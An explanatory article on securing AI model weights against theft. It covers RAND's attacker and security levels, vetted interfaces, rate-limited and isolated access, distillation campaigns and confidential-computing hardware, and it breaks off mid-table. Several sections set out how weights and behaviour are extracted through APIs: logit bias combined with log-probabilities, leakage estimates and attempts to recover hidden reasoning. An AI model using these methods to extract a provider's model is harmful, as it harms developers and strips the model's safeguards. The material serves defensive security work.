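# Using AI model weights without exposing them to theft: vetted code, rate-limited access and isolated machines

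## What are the three ways to use model weights without copying them?

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs are good, and by the end they hold almost everything the model has learned. Running the finished model to get an output is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run inference on their own machines without asking the company that paid for the training, which makes the weights an obvious target for thieves. Security specialists call such a theft exfiltration, which means moving data out of its owner's control without permission.

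The developer cannot lock the weights away, because every customer's question needs them, and so do the experiments and tests that staff run all day. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes three ways for people to use the weights without taking away a copy. A vetted interface lets them call only a few reviewed operations. Rate-limited access lets them run any code, but on a machine that can send out only a little data. An isolated computer or network lets them use the weights freely but has no outside connection.

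### Why a stolen copy is worse than a misused service

When someone misuses a model through its developer's own service, the developer can watch the queries, train the model to refuse some of them, and close the account. None of these controls works on a stolen copy. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring no longer helps once the thief runs the model independently, and that a little more training (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals. The developer also can't recall the copy.

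Stealing a model is also cheap compared with training one. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, about four to every three English words). The half-cent figure somewhat understates the thief's costs, because it is a price per use and the thief must first find machines with enough memory to hold the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, though RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the structure of the weights. Both obstacles are small compared with training a frontier model from scratch.

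A stolen model may lose value when a better one arrives, usually within months. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this depends on what the thief wants. A country trying to catch up economically loses some of its gain when the next generation comes out, although the theft may still have saved it years. A group that wants to use the model for an attack loses nothing, because the model can still do whatever made it dangerous. That seems right, as long as the model offers help with serious harm that freely available models don't.

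Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, and those were mild. RAND counted one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The better known is Meta's Llama, which somebody posted online in 2023. Nevo did not consider it much of a security failure, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Weights that a developer has deliberately published fall outside this subject, since anyone can download them. The case for strict protection therefore rests much more on what a theft would allow, and on break-ins at other well-defended organisations, than on past thefts of models.

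### A secret that is large and seldom read in full

Most secrets, such as passwords, are small, and so are some of the best ideas in AI research. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on protecting research methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas have no natural "size defense", as they put it, and are spread across many people's heads, documents and laptops.

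Weights differ on both counts. A developer can keep them in a few central places, and they are too large for anyone to memorise or read out over the phone. RAND estimated that the frontier models of 2024 were terabytes in size (a terabyte is a trillion bytes) and expected them to grow.

The size of model weights doesn't prevent theft by itself. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a network link of ten gigabits per second can carry it in under 15 minutes. A thief may not even need all of it, since a compressed or partial copy can still be useful. But size does let a defender protect the weights by measuring and limiting how much data leaves a machine. If the machine can send data out only slowly, stealing the weights takes a long time. The same limit wouldn't protect a password, because a password is short enough to send almost instantly even over a slow link.

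People also rarely need to see the weights. To answer a question, the processor reads a huge number of them for each token, and the person receives only a piece of a word. RAND observed that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights. The vetted interface and rate-limited access both depend on this difference between what the processor reads and what the person needs. The isolated machine is for work in which someone does want to look at a large part of the weights.

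### Why encryption and passwords are not enough

The ordinary way to protect a valuable file is to encrypt it and control who may open it. RAND asks for both even at its lowest security levels. Weights must be encrypted in storage and when they cross an untrusted network, and there must be a log of who accessed them and when. From the second level up, the keys must also be kept in a proper key management system.

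The usual kind of encryption protects the weights only while nobody is using them. A computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an attacker who has broken into the machine only has to wait until then. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this was true of the vast majority of computer systems. Special processors that keep the weights secret even from the rest of the computer can reduce the risk, and RAND calls for them at a higher level of security.

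Passwords and permissions have a different weakness, because anyone allowed to read the weights can also copy them. According to Nevo, hundreds of people had access to the weights in 2024, even at the companies that took security most seriously. In a rough calculation he gave Rodriguez and Harris, a chief executive can name 50 employees and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three.

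The estimate is simplistic, as Nevo said, because the 2 percent is a guess and the calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. But even with 99 percent confidence in each person, the chance of a leak only falls to about 40 percent. A well-meaning employee could also be tricked into leaking the weights. RAND noted that a foreign service can pose as someone else and appeal to the employee's convictions, for example by claiming to promote openness when it approaches someone who wants more of it. An outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop gets that employee's permissions without persuading anyone.

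RAND recommends reducing the number of people permitted to access the weights, and this helps. But most of the model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who have access need the weights for their jobs, so it is more useful to ask what kind of access each of them has. Nevo compared them with the public, who in a sense already have access to the weights of commercial models, through a service that only runs inference. He wanted companies to apply the same thinking to their own staff.

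### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts: fourteen senior people from frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-in, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. RAND first assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it protects against, then adjusted these assignments over further rounds of consultation.

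The table gives the five categories of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and the five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both scales unchanged in 2026.

| Attacker | Rough upper limit of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
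| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most untargeted or moderate-effort attacks |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with inside access and far fewer resources | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state institutions | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely to stop most such operations |
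| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording gets weaker at the bottom of the table because RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The levels are organised expert opinion, which RAND offered as a calibration aid and explicitly not as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the levels above it. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

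The three arrangements first appear at SL3 because that level has to address insiders. RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model for SL2, though it concedes that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. An SL3 system has to protect against a disgruntled researcher with a valid password and a criminal group that has stolen one, so being on the approved list should no longer be enough to read the weights file.

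### The three arrangements

With a vetted interface (RAND's alternative A), the security team reviews a small set of operations and certifies that it would be hard to abuse them to extract the full weights. The server that holds the weights runs only those operations. The most common one is inference, in which the user sends text and receives the model's answer without access to the numbers used to compute it. Customers already use models this way, and Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that a developer might want about 50 other reviewed interfaces for its own staff. This approach is less flexible, and several employees at AI companies complained in interviews with the RAND team that predefined code would not let them do their work.

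Rate-limited access (alternative B) addresses that complaint. The researcher can send any code to the secure server, which runs it on the weights and returns the results through an output limit that lets out only a small amount of data in a given time. The limit has to cover every kind of output, because a program could easily disguise weights as something else. A typical use is a researcher running her own analysis. If she wants a chart of some statistic across the weights, the server can send her the few numbers behind it and her laptop can draw the chart. Sending the finished image would use far more of the allowance. How low to set the limit is a separate question, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are worth having. Some thought them very effective and nearly painless, while others thought them useless and crippling.

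On an isolated machine (alternative C), approved engineers can run any code and look at as much output as they want. The computer or network has no connection to the outside, its USB ports and Bluetooth are off, and physical security keeps storage devices from entering or leaving the room. People can still take out what they remember or write down, but RAND assumes this is very little compared with a terabyte. The obvious use is heavy interpretability work (studying what happens inside a model), where a researcher may want to read through large parts of the weights. Nevo mentioned that people dispute whether interpretability needs this much access. RAND considered the arrangement promising for the most flexible uses, but more expensive than the other alternatives and harder to extend to many people.

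### One rule for every copy, in five settings

RAND's rule is that every interface to every copy of the weights must meet at least one approved constraint, so a developer can use different arrangements for different interfaces. RAND suggests these three for the approved list, but a security team may remove one it considers too weak or add others. Nobody, authorised or not, may have direct read access, because it "enables trivial copying". If a developer needs to duplicate the weights, for instance to open a new data centre, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy, which remains under the same controls.

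The rule must cover every copy of the weights because a thief needs only one. Guarding a public service carefully achieves little if anyone on the team can open a second copy on a research server. Much existing practice would fail the rule. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights, and so satisfies none of the three arrangements.

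RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights. In training, the weights change constantly. In research, staff experiment on large trained models, for example by fine-tuning them. In internal deployment, the developer's employees use the model for their work. A public service offers inference to customers over the internet, and may also let them fine-tune the model or see the probability it assigned to each token. In the last setting, another organisation runs the model independently on its own premises, so the developer has to rely on that organisation's locks, guards and administrators.

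## What can a vetted interface allow without leaking the weights?

The simplest vetted interface is the one customers already use. For public inference, RAND suggests a server that accepts only text and returns only output tokens or logits, so customers can't send code or open files. Logits are the model's scores for every possible next token before the software picks one.

Fine-tuning needs more than this. To train a model further, a researcher runs it on an example, measures how wrong the result is (the loss), and works backwards through the model to find which changes to the weights would reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards, works in much the same way. Researchers normally do both with code that has direct access to the weights in memory.

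RAND proposes two fixed operations instead. The forward pass accepts embedding vectors, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens, and returns the results of the model's last layer. The researcher computes her loss from these results on her own machine, together with its gradient, which tells her how much the loss would change if each output changed slightly. The backward pass accepts that gradient and returns the matching gradient for the inputs. In symbols, if the model turns an input x into an output z and the loss is L, she sends ∂L/∂z and the server returns

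∂L/∂x = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂z,

where J is the table of how strongly each output depends on each input. J depends on the weights, but she receives only its product with the gradient she sent.

During the backward pass, the server can also compute a gradient for every weight and update the weights itself. RAND doesn't explicitly describe this step, but the gradients would have to stay on the server, because a full set has one number per weight and a channel that could return it could also carry the model. RAND would open the two operations only to trusted researchers, which makes sense because they reveal much more than the public service does.

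### What "hard to abuse" means

RAND warns that certifying an operation as hard to abuse is much more demanding than checking that its code doesn't copy the weights directly. It gives two examples of code that should fail certification.

An interface could include a function that returns the weight at a given position. An engineer might want this for debugging, and each call returns only a byte or two. But a short program could call it for every position, and at a million calls a second, it would copy a model with a trillion weights in under 12 days.

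The other example is a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss. It can leak the weights, although it looks even safer than the first example because it returns only one number per run. The user's code runs next to the weights and can set that number to anything, including the value of a particular weight. The reviewer can't simply reject every loss function that reads the weights, because ordinary training often includes a penalty on large weights.

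This helps to explain why the forward and backward passes are separate. The researcher computes the loss on her own machine, between the two calls, where there are no weights to read. She can still choose any loss that depends only on the model's outputs. The server would have to offer a penalty on large weights as a fixed option.

A reviewer therefore has to consider a user who calls an operation millions of times, with inputs chosen to extract the weights, and combines it with every other permitted operation. Even the 50 internal interfaces that Nevo had in mind would make 1,225 pairs. Reading the code can't settle whether some combination leaks the weights. At SL4, RAND asks for continuing research and simulated attacks on the weight interfaces, which seems right given that nobody can prove the interfaces don't leak.

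### Keeping the code as the reviewers left it

The certificate covers only the code that the security team read. From SL3 up, RAND calls for at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no exceptions. The developer therefore has to disable the "force" option that software teams often keep for emergencies, and stop anyone with access to the underlying files from editing them outside the approval system.

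The code should also be simple and use as little outside software as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. This is difficult because machine-learning software usually relies on many packages from other people, any of which might contain a flaw or a planted backdoor. RAND acknowledges in its requirements for SL4 that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review for this reason, and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. For a developer whose inference software already works, this may well be the hardest part of adopting a vetted interface.

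After approval, the team keeps a read-only reference copy, which RAND calls a gold image, of all the software that matters to the security of the weights. The team frequently checks every copy in use against the gold image by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes. A mismatch may mean a break-in or a mistake, but someone has to investigate either way, because accidental changes can also weaken security.

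Requiring two approvals stops one dishonest engineer or one stolen account, but it does much less against an attacker who controls several employees' computers and can propose a change from one and approve it from another. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and applying it, so that other people can notice and block it. The wait only helps if somebody reads the proposals, and it delays legitimate fixes.

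An attacker may also exploit a bug in the approved code or take control of the machine running it. Trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that run only approved code, can make these attacks harder. Even if all these protections fail, the attacker can send out only as much data as the interface allows.

### How much 100 tokens a second can carry

RAND recommends limiting how fast each set of credentials can run inference. It estimates that even with a limit of 100 tokens per second, stealing all the weights would probably take months. Whether this estimate is right depends on what the server sends with each token.

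Suppose an attacker has subverted the interface code and makes it send pieces of the weights disguised as model output. The weights take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the figure that *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives for GPT-4. If the server returns only the chosen token, each token can carry log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. At 100 tokens a second, the attacker gets 1,700 bits a second and needs about 150 years to extract all the weights.

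If the server returns the full logits, each token comes with 100,000 scores of 16 bits each, or 200 KB. At 100 tokens a second, that is 20 MB a second, enough to send out the terabyte of weights in about 14 hours.

Commercial services usually fall between these two cases. Customers' software uses their models through an API (application programming interface). *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of how model services leak their training data, puts the usual maximum an API returns at 20 probabilities per token. Twenty token identities, each with a 16-bit score, come to about 660 bits per token.

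| What the server returns at each step | Data per step | Time to send 1 TB at 100 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | about 17 bits | about 150 years |
| 20 tokens with their scores | about 660 bits | just under 4 years |
| Scores for all 100,000 tokens | 200 KB | about 14 hours |

None of these times is on the order of months. The time in the middle row falls to between four and five months if the thief needs only a tenth of the stored data, and RAND advises defenders not to count on a thief needing more than that. The more important comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where the speed of theft differs by a factor of almost 100,000 under the same token limit. RAND mentions logits in parentheses as an alternative to returning tokens, but the two differ greatly in how fast they let weights leak. A cap on tokens is therefore not enough if the interface also returns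 logits.

The 150-year estimate is also generous to the attacker. Weights disguised as tokens would look like gibberish, and RAND's SL3 monitoring should flag large amounts of unreadable output. Making the tokens look like sensible English would use up most of the 17 bits. Weights hidden in logits would be less conspicuous, because people don't read logits. But the limit applies to each set of credentials, so an attacker with many accounts goes proportionally faster unless the service also limits its total output.

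### What honest outputs reveal about the weights

The calculation above assumes that someone has tampered with the server. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that a server running exactly the code its owner intended could also leak some of the weights.

The leak comes from the last step of a language model. The model has by then boiled its input down to a list of numbers, the hidden state, and it multiplies this list by a large matrix to get the logits. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, it has 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. So

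z = W · s,

where s is the hidden state, z is the list of logits and W is the matrix. Although z has 32,000 entries, it can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. Anyone who sees enough complete lists of logits can count those ways and so learn the width of the model. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

No commercial service that the team knew of returned complete lists, but several returned log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities the model computes from its logits) for the few most likely tokens. These services also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. A customer could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list.

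Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and learned their widths, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed those widths. They estimated that extracting the full matrices of these two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect the weights.

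This attack fell far short of stealing a model. In the LLaMA example, the final matrix holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer, and no immediate practical harm from knowing that layer's weights. Still, the attack was the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer (the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots), and it used two features that looked harmless. A team certifying internal interfaces, many of which allow more than a public API does, should expect to miss similar weaknesses.

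OpenAI and Google changed their services before the work came out. Carlini and colleagues described several possible fixes, each with a price:

- A service can remove logit bias, but some customers use it to control the form of the output. A list of forbidden tokens would serve some of them and still block the attack.
- It can refuse any query that uses logit bias and log-probabilities together. The attack then costs about ten times as much, though it remains possible.
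- It can add random noise to the logits, which also makes them less accurate for honest users. RAND lists small noise on log-probabilities among its SL4 measures.
- It can watch for suspicious patterns of queries, but earlier detectors of this kind have often proved easy to evade.

Services now commonly return only the top few probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) analyzes how much this hides. Earlier theory had shown that someone with the complete probabilities could efficiently extract models that satisfy a certain mathematical condition. An observer who sees only the top few can't tell how the rest of the probability is divided among the other tokens, but if the values shown are true probabilities, nothing else is uncertain. For example, if the top 20 tokens account for 98 percent, the observer is unsure only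 about the last 2 percent. Shortening the list therefore removes most of the channel that subverted code could use to leak data, but it is less effective at hiding the output probabilities of a confident model whose code hasn't been subverted.

The operations for researchers are more worrying. If the hidden state has 8,192 numbers, the backward pass returns a gradient of 16 KB for each input token, about 8,000 times as much data as a token's identity. Gradients are also more informative. Carlini and colleagues cited earlier work that used access to gradients to copy a small two-layer network almost bit for bit. They gave several reasons why such methods had not carried over to production language models. One is that these models accept only whole tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input and observe the effect. RAND's forward pass removes that obstacle by accepting embedding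 vectors, but the model's size and more complicated layers are still obstacles.

RAND lists leakage through gradients and inference results among the unsolved questions at SL5. At that level, RAND would restrict the loss function so that the requests expected over a device's lifetime would be too few to extract the weights. Nobody yet knows exactly where to set that restriction, so certifying the backward pass as hard to abuse still means partly trusting the researchers who use it.

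### Copying the skills instead of the weights

An outsider can also copy a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of 25 classes of attack on hosted models, distinguishes this functional imitation from the exact extraction of weights, for which it gives the 2024 attack as an example. In functional imitation, usually called distillation, someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. Distilling a competitor's model requires only ordinary answers, not logits or gradients, so any interface useful enough to sell allows it to some degree.

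In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It also reported that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

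By September Anthropic was accusing seven labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Its count for DeepSeek rose from about 150,000 in the February report to over 12 million in two weeks of July. Some of this growth may reflect better detection.

These counts come from Anthropic, which is also the accuser. It traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It cites the results in support of limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already favoured. The US government has backed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six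 companies and describes distillation as the core of their model development. Moonshot has denied making its Kimi K3 model this way. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, though they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

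Distillation is a worse way to get a model than stealing the weights. In the same report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller model. The imitator has to keep sending queries, which the developer may notice and cut off, whereas someone with the weights has everything at once. One danger of a distilled model, as with a stolen copy, is that it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the reports are even roughly right, several companies still find distillation worth doing on a huge scale.

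### Defences against distillation

A vetted interface can work exactly as certified and still allow distillation, so the developer also has to monitor how people use it. RAND counts mimicry as part of the threat and asks for this monitoring starting at SL3. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because a single request usually provides only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many. RAND wants developers to combine the evidence across all of a user's sessions and across all users at a given time. Combining it across users matters because one reseller in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

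Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so developers hide much of it. One method is to send the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request, so that the developer doesn't have to store it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to recover such hidden reasoning. The operators tried to get the models to reproduce the protected text, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

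OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users around a peak in late July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, but did not say how many succeeded. It closed a route that let someone holding another user's encrypted block recover the contents, and added checks that withhold output that might expose reasoning. Independent researchers had found related flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer exploit them after telling the companies. The weakness came from allowing users both to receive encrypted blocks and to submit them. A review of one operation at a time will miss this kind of weakness, because each operation seems harmless by itself.

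In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) offered early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier (software that sorts requests into suspicious and acceptable) to block extraction. It also bans persistent abusers, caps their use or charges them for blocked queries. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that the company lost significant revenue and refused trillions of tokens of traffic as a result. According to company figures in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, so it should wrongly flag at most about one legitimate request in a thousand.

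That is a large reduction, if it lasts. Anthropic can presumably measure only the extraction it recognises. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company admitted it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences, and that it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

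Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic said that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on distilling Claude Fable 5 when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude and another company's model. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its protections, but according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, this claim rests largely on anonymous sources and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

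The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they know so that they can detect a campaign spread thinly over many services. It also suggests subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. But a customer whom the software wrongly suspects would then get worse answers without knowing why.

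Within one company, the remedy is to apply the same protections everywhere. For sufficiently capable models, RAND rules out any separate API that lacks the usual limits or monitoring. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's next step after the July campaign was to extend the protections on its own products to the copies of its models hosted by partners.

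## Can hardware enforce the interface on a compromised machine?

An attacker can steal the weights without calling or changing the reviewed interface code, so the code would still match its gold image. The interface is one program on a server, and anyone who controls the server's operating system can normally read every program's memory, including the decrypted weights. Someone with physical access may not need to control the operating system, because they can tap the wires that carry data across the circuit board.

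Taking over an operating system is difficult, but a serious attacker can do it. RAND reported that a zero-day, a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The top price is only a quarter of the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state. Zero-days also last. In earlier RAND research, the median time between an exploit developer finding one and an outsider discovering it was five years.

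From SL4 up, RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most for security. It wants purpose-built hardware to enforce the rules there, even if an attacker controls the surrounding software. It proposes a protected area inside the processor, a very simple gateway in front of the server, and a sealed module that the weights can't leave.

### Keeping the key inside the processor

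The protected area is a trusted execution environment, and running sensitive work inside one is called confidential computing. For model weights, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, where outside software can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of the code it is loading and signs them. This signed record, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere check that a genuine chip is running the approved code before they send it anything sensitive.
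3. The weights reach the chip in encrypted form, and only the protected area has the key to decrypt them.
4. Approved code inside the protected area decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the response.

The operating system still starts the work and carries the messages, but the only weights it handles are encrypted.

Companies use confidential computing for many purposes, such as hiding a customer's data from the cloud provider that processes it. A system built for one purpose may not suit another, so RAND sets three conditions for protecting weights:

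- The protected area must resist physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that existing versions for GPUs, the chips on which most large models run, did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the protected area and exist nowhere else.
- The protected area must run only code that the developer has specified, audited and signed in advance. This code may output the model's response, but no weights, no keys and nothing else that the model itself didn't produce.

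A trusted execution environment protects the weights from software outside it, but not from the code inside. If a researcher can load her own script into the protected area, the script can read the weights and send them out. The security team therefore still has to review the interface, and the hardware only ensures that the reviewed code is the code that runs.

Under this arrangement, an attacker who obtained the signing key could sign a program that outputs the weights, and the chip would accept it as approved. A developer would therefore have to guard the key about as carefully as the weights. RAND lists repeated thefts and abuses of the keys that Microsoft uses to mark software as safe for Windows.

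The condition about the encryption key is also harder to meet at scale. A popular service runs the same model on thousands of chips. If each chip has its own key, each needs a separately encrypted copy of the weights. If the chips share a key, the developer needs a way to pass it between them that an attacker can't use.

### The gap between demonstrations and everyday use

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance in a survey of the whole field, drawing on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. But confidential computing was not on the paper's list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which also took into account how hard each one would be and how much others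 were already doing about it.

Gekker and colleagues described a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. One obstacle was managing keys at scale. Another was that security staff can't look inside the protected area, which makes it harder to monitor the system or investigate a suspected break-in. There was also no common standard for attestation, so a developer that combined one company's processors with another's GPUs had to work out how to check each.

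According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft and OpenAI were working together to bring confidential computing to production inference, as were Amazon and Anthropic. Most current efforts cover only inference, although training and fine-tuning expose the same weights. If a developer protected only its public service, a thief could attack the training cluster instead, which would be easier.

In tests, confidential computing has slowed inference only fairly slightly, at least on a modest scale. Zhu, Yin and colleagues ran several language models on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Turning on the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent and made almost no difference for the larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, so the relative slowdown was smaller when the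 GPU had more computing to do.

These models were much smaller than frontier models, which run across many chips that constantly exchange data. The result is therefore weak evidence about the overhead of encrypting all that traffic, or about the overhead during training. Gekker and colleagues still listed thorough benchmarks across different hardware, models and workloads as work that needed to be done.

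### A gateway that cannot run other programs

Even with confidential computing, requests must enter the protected system and responses must leave it. An ordinary server could handle this traffic, but an attacker who broke into it would gain a general-purpose computer next to the weights. They could install tools, open new connections and probe the machines behind it.

At SL4, RAND wants every connection between the protected system and the outside world to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. The gateway should have very few features and accept only requests for inference and, if necessary, training or fine-tuning.

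RAND suggests two kinds of chip. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that engineers can configure after manufacture. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its function fixed when it is made, and RAND suggests it for especially stable interfaces. The FPGA is more practical for a service that changes every few months, but the developer must then control who can reconfigure it, or an attacker could load a more permissive design.

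A simple gateway is also easier to check. At SL5, RAND asks for formal verification of the hardware critical to the weights' security, meaning a mathematical proof that the circuit meets its specification. This is far more realistic for a small gateway than for a whole server. At the same level, RAND asks that the gateway add noise and delays, because an attacker can sometimes work out secret values from how long a computation takes.

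This kind of gateway controls the form of the traffic much better than its meaning. If an attacker subverts the server behind it, the server can still send out weights disguised as tokens. The gateway therefore works best with confidential computing, which makes the server harder to subvert, and a limit on total output.

### A sealed module for the weights

RAND's strongest proposal for models in everyday use is based on the hardware security modules that organisations use to protect their most important cryptographic keys. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request, for example to sign a document, without ever revealing it. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most sensitive keys this way, because they need to use the keys but a thief with a copy could impersonate almost any site.

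RAND suggests a similar device for machine learning. It would store the weights inside the device, whereas ordinary confidential computing may keep only their decryption key in the protected area and store the encrypted weights elsewhere. The device would offer inference and limited fine-tuning, but no operation that outputs the weights. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect it from people with physical access.

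The hardware would enforce these limits, in addition to any checks on signed code. This should remove much of the danger of a stolen signing key, because even a validly signed program could not make the module output the weights directly. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches. It leaves fewer places to attack, it depends less on staff configuring everything correctly, and no group of employees could get the weights out even if they all agreed to. It would not stop people from abusing the permitted operations, for example by distilling the model.

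RAND expects every production copy of a model at SL5 to run in such modules, whether it serves the public, the developer's own staff or a customer on the customer's premises. If training inside the modules is impossible, the developer would train the model on an isolated network and load the weights into the modules there. The modules would be the only storage devices allowed to carry the weights out.

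RAND knew of no existing device like this in 2024. The comparison with cryptographic keys is less useful for the engineering than for the security argument. A key takes up a few kilobytes at most, so a terabyte of weights is hundreds of millions of times larger. Signing a document also takes very little computing, while a frontier model needs many powerful chips with fast connections and heavy cooling. The developer would have to seal all of these chips in one enclosure or protect the links between several enclosures.

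RAND left several design questions open. The modules might need to copy weights to one another when demand rises, but any way of copying them could also be used to steal them. If the modules also supported training, they would have to keep the changing weights synchronised across chips. Researchers would also want to vary the model's design and the loss function, but a fixed device is secure partly because it doesn't allow this.

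Experts ranked a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth in importance in a July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, who still described it as something to design and build. This support is not entirely independent of the RAND report, since Sella Nevo and one other person helped write both documents, although a wider group did the ranking.

### What AI chips still lacked in 2026

The most detailed public list of what the chips would need comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. These include hardware security features, because a developer can't add a missing one to a chip after buying it.

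The draft distinguishes the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does most of the model's arithmetic) from the host (the ordinary computer that controls it). The draft assumes that an attacker may already control the host, and most of its requirements follow from this.

| What the accelerator must have | What it protects against |
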